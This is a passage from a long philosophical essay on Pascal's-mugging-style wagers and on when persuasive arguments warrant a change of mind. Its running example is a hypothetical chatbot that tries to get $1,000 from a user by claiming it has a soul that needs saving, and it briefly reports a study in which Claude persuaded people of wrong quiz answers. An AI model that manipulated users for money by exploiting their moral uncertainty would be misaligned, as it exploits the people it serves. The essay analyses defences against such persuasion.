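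Timidity also makes your choices depend on places you can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two options. One creates N happy lives with probability p, and the other creates n happy lives with probability q, where N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q. The first is obviously better. Now suppose a distant galaxy will contain n happy lives in exactly the cases where the first option succeeds.

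| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy, whatever you do | n | 0 | 0 |
| Total if you choose the first option | n + N | 0 | 0 |
| Total if you choose the second option | n | n | 0 |

Across the whole universe, the second option gives n lives with probability p + q, slightly more than p. Timidity means that in some case like this, no number of extra lives makes up for losing that small extra probability. In that case, the first option is no longer better, only because of a galaxy that nobody can reach.

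### Wilkinson's Indology argument

Wilkinson considers a related argument even more damaging. It relies on a principle that decision theorists hardly dispute, which is that you should prefer a gamble that stochastically dominates another. A gamble does this if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels.

Suppose you reject fanaticism, and think a sure gain of 1 unit of value is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of any reward, however large. Suppose you also care about the total value in the history of the world, including how well people lived in the Indus Valley civilisation (3300 to 1300 BCE). Archaeologists know little about how well those people lived, so your estimate could be wrong by a million units or more in either direction, and extreme errors are not very rare.

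For any level that the world's total might reach, a sure gain of 1 unit makes the difference only if the past left the total less than one unit short. With an error of that size, the chance of this is at most about one in three million. The long shot makes the difference if it pays off and the past left the total short by no more than the reward. At a middling level, where the past is as likely as not to have fallen short, the chance of that is about one in two million. If your uncertainty has the right shape and the reward is large enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure gain to bring the total to every level. It therefore dominates the sure gain, and a reasoner must prefer it.

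But you could also study the Indus Valley. Whatever you found would remove your uncertainty and return you to your original view that the long shot is no better than the sure gain. So you must prefer the long shot today while knowing that every possible discovery would change your mind. Wilkinson thinks it is more reasonable to become a fanatic than to accept this.

### Why these arguments don't settle it

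*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) finds that the general principles behind the arguments about distant galaxies and the Indus Valley cause as much trouble for fanatics as for anyone else.

The galaxy argument relies on the idea that if one option is better than another, adding the same distant events to both doesn't change which is better. Russell tests this idea on a coin game called W. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, you create 2ⁿ happy lives. Two other games, X and Y, have the same odds but always create one fewer life. W is clearly better than either. If the idea is right, playing W here, with the same result repeated in a distant galaxy, should be better than playing X here and Y there.

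One extra coin can link the games. If it lands heads, X yields one life and Y yields one less than twice the result of W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each keep the odds they had before, but together they now always yield twice the result of W, which is what the two copies of W yield. The pair of Ws would then have to be better than a pair that always yields the same number of lives. So if only the number of lives matters, the idea that distant events are irrelevant is inconsistent with stochastic dominance. A version of the idea that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent, and still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts that anyone has a reason to believe the restricted version that isn't also a reason to believe the original.

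The Indology argument has a worse problem. It assumes that you shouldn't prefer one option to another if no possible discovery would leave you with that preference. Together with stochastic dominance, this assumption implies that fanaticism is false. A fanatic can always construct a game like W that is better than every one of its possible results. If she is offered two such games, the second slightly more generous, she prefers the second. But once she learns the second game's result, she would rather have the first, whatever that result is. So she too has a preference that she knows every possible discovery would reverse, which was the objection to rejecting fanaticism.

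Russell shows that arguments for fanaticism can be repaired by using weaker assumptions, but concludes that every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. The chatbot therefore can't truthfully tell its user that decision theory requires her to be a fanatic.

### The price of being a fanatic

If a tiny chance of a huge finite reward can outweigh any sure good, the same chance of an infinite reward can too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, though not certain, that infinite value is impossible. They could build a superb society, but if they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value instead, and continue even as they grew more certain that it would fail.

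Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that fanatics should already be searching for actions that make infinite value very slightly more likely, because nobody can be completely sure that it is out of reach. Hiller and Hasan hoped that remote possibilities on each side would cancel, but Barrett thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if they cancelled exactly in every case. He rejects fanaticism in favour of the moderate, common-sense view that some chances are too small to justify giving up a sure good.

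However, being fairly sure that fanaticism is false may not be enough to protect the user. Many philosophers think that people should treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, weighing each theory by its probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that on this approach, given some standard assumptions, any credence in a fanatical theory makes a person's own preferences fanatical. The fanatical theory places no limit on how much is at stake, so the weighted total has no limit either. The chatbot could exploit this by conceding that fanaticism is probably wrong, then asking the user to bet on it anyway because of what she would lose if it were right.

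She can refuse to treat the rule as another bet. Beckstead and Thomas mention two positions that allow this. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend acting on whichever theory you find most probable. Others deny that any interesting rules exist for handling this kind of uncertainty.

### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to limit how much a promise can count, however large it grows, is bounded utility. Each outcome gets a utility (a number for how much it should weigh in a decision), and no utility can exceed a ceiling U. A chance p of any outcome is then worth at most p × U.

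Whether this protects the user depends on where her ceiling is. If the best possible outcome is worth $500 million to her, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth at most $500, and she should refuse to pay $1,000. If her ceiling is $1 trillion, the same chance could be worth $1 million, and she might have to pay. But with any ceiling, no promise can succeed if her credence in it is below $1,000 divided by the ceiling, or one in a billion for the $1 trillion ceiling. At some point promising a larger outcome no longer helps, and the chatbot would have to make its claim more believable.

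A ceiling also has odd effects on ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas describe two options that depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives you 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, you suffer an hour of misery under the first and an hour and one second under the second. If 10¹⁰ years already brings you very close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra years, making the first option better.

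A ceiling also doesn't get rid of long shots. In another of their examples, people in a utopia have good historical evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but according to a conspiracy theory, someone forged the records. They can either help everyone alive modestly or choose an option that helps a few people only if the theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone adds almost nothing. So they may have to choose the second option, even though it will almost certainly help no one.

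Some people find a ceiling natural when the stake is their own life, since they can imagine having had enough. A ceiling is much harder to accept for other people's suffering, because it would mean that beyond some point further misery hardly matters. The defence is therefore weaker against the chatbot, whose request is on behalf of another being.

### Treating small chances as zero

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently defended versions of this idea. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, ignoring very small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging. If the user ignores chances below one in 100,000, they give no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving a soul, whatever the soul is worth.

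Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simple version fails because you can divide any outcome into more specific ones. "Ten years of happy life" might have a probability of a half, but each exact way those years could go has a probability far below the threshold, so the rule would ignore the ten years entirely. They propose a repair called tail discounting, which sets aside the best and worst results of each gamble, up to some small total probability, and uses them only to break ties.

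Under the repaired rule, rankings still change abruptly at the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one happy life with a probability just above it. If value has no upper limit, the rule is also as fanatical as before above the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, any sure good is worse than a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough reward.

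To get past the threshold, the chatbot needs to raise the user's credence from one in a million to 1.1 in 100,000, an elevenfold increase, and under deep uncertainty she has no evidence to rule out the higher figure. A threshold far above her credence would make her safer, but she would then also ignore risks that most people think deserve attention.

Discounting can also cost people money through a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave you with less than if you had refused them all. Kosonen considers one type of money pump an especially difficult challenge for the view. As a simplified example, suppose you ignore chances below 1%, and you hold a ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads. You know that if it does, a dealer will offer to exchange the $10 for a 1.5% chance of $1 million. You would accept that offer, because 1.5% is above your threshold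 and the chance is worth $15,000. Before the toss, however, your chance of winning the million is only 0.75%, which you count as zero, so the exchange looks like a way of losing $10. You would therefore pay the dealer $1 now to promise not to make the offer. This leaves you $1 poorer than if you had kept the ticket and later refused the exchange.

Small chances also add up. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, mentions the objection that someone who ignores every small risk of catastrophe may make catastrophe nearly inevitable. If you take a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe a million times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

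### Tarsney's middle position

Christian Tarsney has also defended a much more minimal rule, whose only requirement is stochastic dominance. If neither of two gambles dominates the other, neither is better, and you may choose either. This seems to let the user refuse. But uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the long shot dominate, a result of Tarsney's that the Indology argument builds on. For one common shape of uncertainty, Wilkinson's formula says the spread must be at least the sure gain divided by the long shot's probability. With a sure gain of $1,000 and a probability of one in a million, that is $1 billion. A user who counts only how her own life goes is probably not that uncertain, but one who counts all the value in the universe almost certainly is, so the rule might require her to pay if enough is at stake.

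In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney asks whether rationality could require people to turn down long shots. A fully anti-fanatical rule would have to cover small changes in probability as well as choices between a sure thing and a tiny chance. Your vote, for instance, slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which may already be near a half. So the rule has to be that for some sure improvement and some small enough probability, you always take the improvement, even if the alternative is to shift that much probability from a terrible outcome to a wonderful one.

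Tarsney proves that anyone who follows this rule will have cyclic preferences, such as preferring one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The table gives a small version of his proof. It has three equally likely states, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. To keep the example short, the table treats a probability of one in three as small enough to neglect.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
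|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade improves the outcome by one step in every state, then lowers it by four steps in one state. The anti-fanatic accepts every trade because she prefers a sure improvement to avoiding a one-in-three chance of a loss. After three trades, she has gone from a certain 4 to a certain 3. With a threshold of one in a million, the same thing happens over a million trades.

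The proof assumes only that for any outcome, a better one is possible, that you should prefer the better of two certain outcomes, and that your preferences shouldn't form a loop. Bounded utility and tail discounting normally avoid the loop, but only because they are not fully anti-fanatical. Both can favour the long shot when the choice involves small shifts in middling probabilities.

This is a serious objection to anti-fanaticism as a theory of rational choice, but it matters much less to someone dealing with a chatbot. Tarsney notes that if you ignore differences in probability smaller than one in 10¹⁵, your preferences need not contain any loop shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so it would be hard for a swindler to exploit you this way.

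Tarsney himself suggests that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. A person may have no preference between the sure good and the long shot. Either choice is then permissible, but each one limits which later choices are. In the table, someone who accepts the first two trades has to refuse the third, because by then she has ranked her current gamble at least as high as her original one, and the original is better than the one on offer. This does not make anti-fanatical preferences permissible, since they still lead to the loop, but people may leave gaps in their preferences and act much as an anti-fanatic would for a very long time.

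This lets the user refuse without showing that paying would be irrational. But it doesn't give her a reason to refuse, and the chatbot could point out that she is equally permitted to pay. Tarsney also leaves the arguments for fanaticism unanswered, so a committed fanatic need not adopt the middle position.

### Kaczmarek's Mugger and Moonshot

Most of this debate assumes that if you accept fanaticism, muggers can exploit you. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks that whether to accept fanaticism and whether muggers can exploit you are separate questions. He compares two offers, each in return for pocket change.

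Kaczmarek compares two offers that he stipulates have the same expected value. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a magic spell that will save a quadrillion people in an alternate dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer and accept the warlord's, and expects that many people would do the same. A rule based only on probabilities and values can't explain why. If the probabilities are also similar, a fanatic should accept both offers, and someone who discounts small probabilities should refuse both.

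The difference, he argues, is that Mugger requires the world to work in a way we don't think it does. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but cold snaps happen. Ten heads in a row is also unlikely, but it is consistent with what we know about coins.

Kaczmarek first tries to measure how much your understanding of the world would have to change for an outcome to occur, so that you could ignore outcomes that require too large a change. This fails when you are unsure which theory is true. Suppose you give equal credence to string theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival accounts of how gravity works at the smallest scales. You have built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if it is false. Destruction is outlandish according to loop quantum gravity, and averaged over both theories it might still look outlandish enough to ignore. But you obviously shouldn't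 switch on a device that has a 50% chance of destroying the world.

He therefore brings probability back in, but applies it to whole models of the world instead of single events. An outcome is outlandish if it occurs only in models that together receive a tiny share of your credence, and that you might not have considered if a theory of rational choice hadn't told you to. You may ignore outlandish outcomes when deciding. Magic that works across dimensions occurs only in such models, so you can treat the mugger's offer as a certain loss of pocket change. Snow occurs in models you firmly believe, so you have to include it in your calculation. You also have to include the device that might destroy the world.

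Someone who accepts this rule can still be fanatical about gambles that depend on snow. Kaczmarek admits that the rule doesn't stop ordinary lies. For example, the warlord might throw the medicine into the sea whether or not it snows. The rule only stops a mugger from making up for an implausible story by promising a larger reward, because a large enough reward would require magic or something like it.

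That point may be a long way off. Balfour's stranger in the pub relied on plausible facts about the long-term future, and Tarsney quotes an estimate by Bostrom that a spacefaring civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. Many scientifically minded people take such futures seriously, so a persuader can appeal to astronomical stakes while staying within those people's model of the world. Beckstead and Thomas think infinite value is also possible given what cosmologists know, and Kaczmarek's test might not exclude that either.

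Another problem arises because Kaczmarek's rule permits you to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require you to. Suppose someone offers you two equally unlikely magical bets, and one pays twice as much as the other. The rule would let you ignore the better prize, count the worse one, and choose the worse bet. A stricter rule that made it irrational to count outlandish outcomes would prevent this, but Kaczmarek is reluctant to call everyone who takes a chance on them irrational.

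### Souls and copies

The test works best when a person has a settled picture of the world, as most people do about magic spells. Few people have one about personal identity. Someone who is 80% confident that she would survive uploading still gives a 20% chance to the view that she would die. She takes both views seriously, so the test excludes neither, and she has to go back to her decision table. This is the right result, since a 20% chance of death deserves her attention, but the test doesn't help her choose.

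Whether a user can ignore the chatbot's appeal to souls depends on what she already believes. She can ignore it if she thinks that everything is physical and had never considered that software might have a soul until the chatbot raised it. If she is 60% confident that humans have souls, she can't dismiss souls in general. But her $1,000 does what the chatbot promises only if programs have souls too, switching off a computer harms them, and the money prevents it. She should apply the test to this whole combination, which she may think very unlikely. If her religion teaches that everything that thinks has a soul that needs protecting, though, the request isn't outlandish to her, and she should count the enormous stake.

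Two honest people can therefore reach opposite answers, and a persuader can try to change the user's beliefs about the world instead of increasing the promised reward. The word "tiny" also leaves a threshold unstated, as it does in discounting small probabilities. If months of friendly conversation raise the user's credence that souls exist in software to 1%, she may no longer be entitled to ignore them.

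The last part of the test is more useful here because it concerns the history of a belief and needs no number. The user can ask whether she would have given the idea any credence if nobody had told her that ruling it out was arrogant. She can answer more reliably if she wrote down what she thought about souls, copies and machine minds before anyone asked her for money. Even an honest answer can mislead her, because people have often failed to consider things that were true. Someone brought up to believe that animals are machines might never have wondered whether a dog feels pain, and the test would let him dismiss that possibility.

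### What each rule means for the $1,000

The user can set a policy for requests of this kind without a complete theory of rational choice. Tarsney's middle position permits her to refuse, and she can use Kaczmarek's test to decide when to do so. She could decide in advance not to pay when the benefit occurs only in a picture of the world that she scarcely believes and would not have considered without the request. The policy doesn't depend on the size of the promised reward, so the chatbot can't change her answer by promising more. The drawback is that she will have failed the chatbot if it does have a soul that needs her money.

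The table assumes that she sees a one-in-a-million chance that paying would save the soul, and that the chatbot can claim a stake of any size.

| Rule | What she should do | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism | Pay once the stake is large enough, unless the money could buy a better long shot | Any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite good |
| Bounded utility | Refuse if her ceiling is below $1 billion; otherwise a large enough stake can justify paying | Near the ceiling, a second of misery can outweigh an almost unlimited number of happy years |
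| Discounting small probabilities | Refuse, if her threshold is above one in a million | A minute change in probability decides whether an enormous reward counts for nothing or outweighs everything |
| Stochastic dominance alone | Either, unless her uncertainty about the rest of the world makes paying dominate | It leaves a great many choices without an answer |
| Full anti-fanaticism | Refuse, if she counts one in a million as small enough | A long series of trades, each of which she prefers, ends in a certain loss |
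| Tarsney's middle position | Either, if her past choices don't commit her | It gives her no reason to refuse if she feels inclined to pay |
| Kaczmarek's test | She may refuse if the benefit occurs only in models she scarcely believes | If her picture of the world is wrong, she may ignore a real victim |

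## Deciding whether a convincing argument should change your mind

Most of these rules start from a credence that the user already has. But a persuader can also try to change that credence, perhaps with an argument in which the user can find no mistake. There are good reasons to think that she often shouldn't change her mind in that case, even if honesty seems to require it, though these reasons protect her better against an ordinary false claim than against a wager.

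### Epistemic learned helplessness

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading pseudohistory when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed so plainly right that he hardly saw the point of looking for rebuttals. When he did read some, they seemed just as plainly right, and he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and changed his mind again, and so on for several more rounds.

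Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and each had an apparently overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and others to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. At most one of these four convincing cases could be right. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend 30 years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now shows him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and keep his earlier belief.

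He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and thinks it is correct reasoning. If he knows false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should keep the credence he had. He thinks most people are right to have this attitude, since a swindler or a smooth-talking partner could otherwise argue them into anything.

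Alexander admits this helplessness has drawbacks. It protects whatever a person grew up believing, and in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He suspects that people who never become helpless in this way are more likely to turn into terrorists or homeopaths, because they act on good arguments. But he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong and make others willing to consider it. He limits his own helplessness mostly to fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

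### How far a convincing case should move you

Alexander's reasoning covers the extreme case in which true and false arguments are equally convincing. Often the truth is somewhat easier to argue for, so a convincing case is some evidence that the claim is true. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the share of true claims for which a source can make a convincing case, divided by the share of false claims for which it can do the same.

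Suppose the user's credence in a claim is 1%, and the source can argue convincingly for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Out of 10,000 claims like this one, 100 are true, and the source makes a convincing case for 90 of them. The other 9,900 are false, and it makes a convincing case for 7,920 of those. Only 90 of the 8,010 convincing cases support a true claim, so hearing one should raise her credence from 1% to about 1.1%.

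A clumsier source might do equally well with true claims but make a convincing case for only 10% of false ones. It would then produce 90 convincing cases for true claims and 990 for false ones. About 8.3% of its convincing cases (90 of 1,080) would be for true claims, so she should change her view much more.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The table shows the results for several sources, each of which can argue convincingly for 90% of true claims.

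| False claims it can argue convincingly | Likelihood ratio | New credence, starting from 1% | New credence, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.125 | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8% | 1.8 in a million |
| 10% | 9 | 8.3% | 9 in a million |
| 1% | 90 | 48% | 90 in a million |

If a user initially gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true and ignores chances below one in 100,000, a convincing argument from the clumsy source could still leave the claim just below that threshold.

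A convincing argument from a more capable persuader may therefore justify a smaller change of mind. If true claims are already easy to defend, extra skill does little to help them, but it can make many more false claims sound right. The quiz experiment that compared Claude with paid human persuaders shows this effect on a small scale. People accepted right answers at about 1.9 times the rate of wrong ones when Claude was persuading them, and about 2.4 times when humans were, so Claude's success was weaker evidence that an answer was right. These ratios are rough because some people would have chosen the same answers without being persuaded.

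Skill doesn't always have this effect. If a system improved only at defending true claims, or declined to argue for anything it had good reason to think false, a convincing case from it would deserve more weight than before. But the user would need a way to know she was talking to such a system.

Nobody can look up these percentages for claims about souls, because no one has been able to sort such claims into true and false. The user can still get a rough idea as Alexander did, by listening to the other side. She could ask the chatbot to argue that its soul is trapped and that switching the machine off would release it. If this argument convinces her about as much as the original appeal, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 for that system on that subject.

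### When she can check the evidence

The calculation uses only the fact that an argument convinced her. She may learn much more by checking part of the argument herself. Suppose the skilled source has brought her credence to 1.1%, and its claim implies a prediction she can look up. If such a prediction would turn out right for 90% of true claims and only 1% of false ones, and this one does turn out right, her credence should rise to about 51%. The persuader's eloquence doesn't affect this step, because it can't alter the record she consults.

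In mathematics, the extreme case, a system that could persuade anyone of a false theorem still couldn't produce a valid proof of it, so a proof that passes a reliable checking program deserves belief however persuasive its author is. Checking claims in medicine is slower and less certain. Alexander defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them and reviewers have combined the results, because so many single studies turn out to be wrong.

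Even true and checkable evidence can mislead if the persuader has chosen it. In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, the philosopher Bernhard Salow (2024) imagines that you read in a newspaper that Arsenal won last night's match. There are so many newspapers that at least one has probably printed the wrong result. If somebody picks out a paper because it disagrees with yours, you can reasonably go on believing that Arsenal won, since anyone looking for a paper that disagrees will usually find a mistaken one. A chatbot does something similar when it selects facts to support a request for money. The user should ask which facts it could have shown her if its claim were false. If they would be much the same, they shouldn't change her mind.

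### Knowing that an argument misleads without finding the flaw

Alexander keeps his old belief because he distrusts his judgment of the new argument. Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) gives a bolder defence of keeping a belief, which starts from what a person knows. Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. By his definition, an open-minded person must, among other things, be willing to lose confidence in a belief when she meets such an argument against it. He thinks people should often refuse to be open-minded in this sense, and he argues for this in three steps.

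1. You can know that a conclusion is false even when the argument for it is apparently flawless.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. For example, if you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.
3. If an argument is misleading, meaning that its conclusion is false, that is normally a decisive reason not to lose confidence because of it.

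It follows that when you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't be open-minded towards it.

The first step is the controversial one, though everyone accepts some examples of it. You know that 1 doesn't equal 0 before you spot the division by zero in a trick proof that it does, and you know that things move even if you can't find the flaw in Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Fantl also imagines a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer can't explain how the fingerprints got there but still knows who committed the murder.

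He extends this to subjects people disagree about, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Clever people have a motive to devise arguments for any controversial view, and many of those arguments rely on methods that a layperson can't assess. She should therefore expect to meet some that she can't fault, even against things she knows. Disputes often have apparently flawless arguments on both sides, and at most one side is right, so a large share of these arguments have false conclusions. An argument like this is only weak evidence for its conclusion, and strong support for the original belief can outweigh it.

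Resisting an argument that seems flawless can look like arrogance. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when it is justified and when it is dogmatism. In a passage that Fantl quotes, he says you should look for the best explanation of your failure to find a flaw. Sometimes that explanation is your own limited ability, and then standing firm is a form of modesty.

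Kelly, in *Online Papers*, interprets Socrates' ideal of following the argument where it leads as "a kind of modalized reasonableness", roughly a disposition to respond reasonably to whatever arguments and evidence you might meet. On this reading, you don't have to accept every conclusion whose premises sound right. A valid argument shows only that you can't consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, so you may reject a premise instead. Ten independent premises that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 60% chance of all being true. If you have excellent grounds for thinking the conclusion false, you have good reason to doubt at least one premise.

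### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's principle seems to allow people to ignore all opposing evidence. Saul Kripke discovered this problem, and Gilbert Harman first published it in 1973. If you know that Tom stole a book, any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it supports something false. You can work this out in advance and decide to ignore whatever anyone says in Tom's defence. But knowing something today surely doesn't entitle you to ignore all future evidence against it.

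Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If a reliable witness says that Tom was abroad, you no longer know that he stole the book, so you no longer know that the witness's evidence is misleading. Fantl agrees that this sometimes happens. If many historians testified that George Washington was not the first American president, you would stop knowing that he was. But he thinks that knowledge often survives an argument of a kind you already expected to meet. He compares this to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Sam sees trouble at home in a magic mirror and wants to turn back. Galadriel reminds him that he knew there might be trouble when he decided to go on.

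Harman's answer doesn't explain why, while you still know that Tom is guilty, you shouldn't take a pill that will stop you from ever changing your mind, or avoid everyone who might defend him. Many philosophers reply that nearly everything we know has some chance of being false, and that this chance should count in decisions. If you are 99% sure that Tom is guilty and are about to send him to prison, the 1% chance that a witness will save an innocent man may be reason enough to listen. This reply gives weight to a small chance of error when the stakes are high, which is all the chatbot's argument requires.

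Salow thinks we can solve the puzzle without taking a position on small chances. If you believe the *Times* report that Arsenal won, you normally expect the *Guardian* to report a win too, so you have no reason to avoid reading it. If you think the *Guardian* might report a defeat, you would no longer be entitled to assume that Arsenal had won if it did, so you can't conclude now that you would be better off not reading it.

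Salow assumes that you expect to respond to evidence rationally, and notes that if you don't expect to, avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic. This exception matters when a skilled persuader is supplying the evidence. If a user has noticed that long conversations with a chatbot leave her with beliefs she can't defend the next morning, she has a good reason to end the conversation, even if she can't answer the chatbot's latest argument.

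### Whether amateurs are safer than experts

Fantl also concludes that a layperson can sometimes dismiss a clever argument more safely than an expert can. Suppose an argument for psychic powers relies on advanced statistics. A statistician would usually find any mistake in it, so it is surprising if she finds none. Someone who knows no statistics wouldn't find a mistake even if there were one.

The earlier figures illustrate this if we apply them to the listener's skill instead of the persuader's. Suppose both people find 90% of sound arguments flawless, but the statistician misses the mistake in 10% of bad ones and the layperson misses it in 80%. If both start with a credence of 1% in psychic powers and find an argument for them flawless, the statistician should move to about 8.3% and the layperson only to about 1.1%. Fantl adds the condition that the layperson's own belief must rest on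 something she is good at judging. She may meet this condition if she rejects psychic powers because of a lifetime's experience of the world, but not if she rejects them because of other statistics that she doesn't understand.

Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that you can read an article by industry-funded scientists denying that smoking causes cancer, fail to find the mistake, and still know that smoking causes cancer. But he gives a different reason, which is that you know experts agree about smoking and that the writers may be biased. Fantl thinks that a layperson can sometimes rely on how obvious something feels instead. Ballantyne answers that this feeling is reliable only if it has been trained on enough of the relevant evidence, and that an amateur has seen too little.

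Fantl also imagines an amateur who thinks she may be keeping her view only because she was too lazy to become an expert. An expert who found the same argument flawless would have to change her mind at least a little, so perhaps the amateur should too. Fantl replies that the amateur can reason that the argument would worry her even if it were bad, because she doesn't understand it, and that an expert could probably say where it goes wrong. If she learns that the experts can't find a flaw either, she has new evidence and may no longer know that the conclusion is false. Fantl's reply seems right, and it suggests that showing the argument to someone who would probably spot a mistake is a better test than looking for one herself.

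Fantl points out that it is obvious, even without training in moral philosophy, that some acts are horribly wrong. Laypeople also have other strong support for much of what they believe, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. These examples show that amateurs can know a great deal, but they help less with the question of whether software has a soul. A user's sense that a chatbot obviously has no soul comes from a lifetime among people, animals and much simpler machines, and no one has been able to check whether it is right.

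Ballantyne's most practical objection is that people often can't tell whether they know something or merely think they do. Someone who wrongly believes she knows something will use Fantl's principle to dismiss arguments she ought to hear. Fantl accepts this but says it is true of any sound advice. For example, it is safe to give someone with a peanut allergy a dish that contains no peanuts, even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients could kill somebody by following this advice. The comparison is fair, but a cook can check the label, whereas a user who wonders whether she really knows that the chatbot has no soul has nothing similar to check.

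Ballantyne also suggests that open-mindedness might just be a willingness to keep thinking about an argument, without deciding in advance whether it could persuade you. Fantl doubts that this is enough. A scholar could study Zeno's arguments against motion for a lifetime without ever suspecting that nothing moves, and it would be odd to call that scholar open-minded about them. Whichever definition is better, the example shows that being curious about an argument doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The user can be fascinated by the chatbot's argument and discuss it for weeks without parting with her money.

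### Talking to someone who has accepted the argument

You may be sure that an argument is misleading and still want to discuss it with a friend who believes it. Fantl thinks this is often a mistake, because you will probably put your friend on the defensive if you admit that nothing they say will change your mind, and you are manipulating them if you hide it.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. She imagines a friend who loses a job, spends months at home on social media and starts to repeat claims from QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. She would listen and try to understand what drew the friend to these ideas, without treating them as possibly true. People can tell a heroin user they are worried without pretending they might come to approve of the drug, and leaving some things unsaid isn't the same as deceiving. She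 thinks the friend could even share her aim, if that aim is to help the friend regain independence.

Fantl agrees that this can work, especially between close friends, but he thinks it takes unusual charm. The friend believes they have discovered something important and wants a point-by-point discussion, not sympathy. They might refuse to talk if they knew the other person's mind was closed. Fantl compares keeping quiet about this to an estate agent not telling a buyer that the sellers are avowed Nazis, since the buyer could reasonably back out if they knew.

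Someone whose father has started sending money to a chatbot faces the same difficulty. McCormick's approach seems to suit that case better than Fantl fears, because the two can honestly discuss whether the father is lonely, whether he knows where the money goes, and much else without debating whether the chatbot has a soul.

### Deferring to experts

Alexander trusts archaeologists because he can't judge the arguments himself. Michael Huemer makes this into general advice in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* He compares three ways an ordinary person could respond to a public controversy: accept what most experts think, assess the arguments herself, or suspend judgment. Huemer thinks assessing the arguments, which teachers usually recommend, is almost never the best choice for someone who wants true beliefs.

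If you could use only one of two instruments, you would choose one that is right 80% of the time over one that is right 60% of the time. Huemer thinks the same applies when one of the instruments is your own judgment. If you study the arguments and reach a different conclusion from the one experts agree on, you are probably the one who has made a mistake. Where experts disagree, people who know more than you have failed to settle the question, so he thinks you shouldn't trust your own answer either. You could try to combine your assessment with theirs, but Huemer expects you would give your own far too much weight.

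He supports this with a puzzle. A student who has passed a course in critical thinking studies a difficult question about the nature of morality and tells you their conclusion. You probably wouldn't adopt the student's view on that basis. But if the method isn't reliable enough for you to trust the result, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

Huemer makes exceptions for personal decisions that nobody discusses publicly, and for subjects on which the experts are too biased to consider the arguments properly. Experts also present a difficulty that his instruments don't, because a person needs some judgment of her own to decide who the experts are. A chatbot can easily name distinguished philosophers who take machine minds seriously and leave out those who don't.

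In the $1,000 case, the user can defer to experts on some points, such as how the company stores its models. Informed people disagree about whether software could have a soul or whether an upload would be you, so Huemer would advise her to suspend judgment on those questions. She would still have to decide what to do with her money.

### Why refusing to update does not stop a wager

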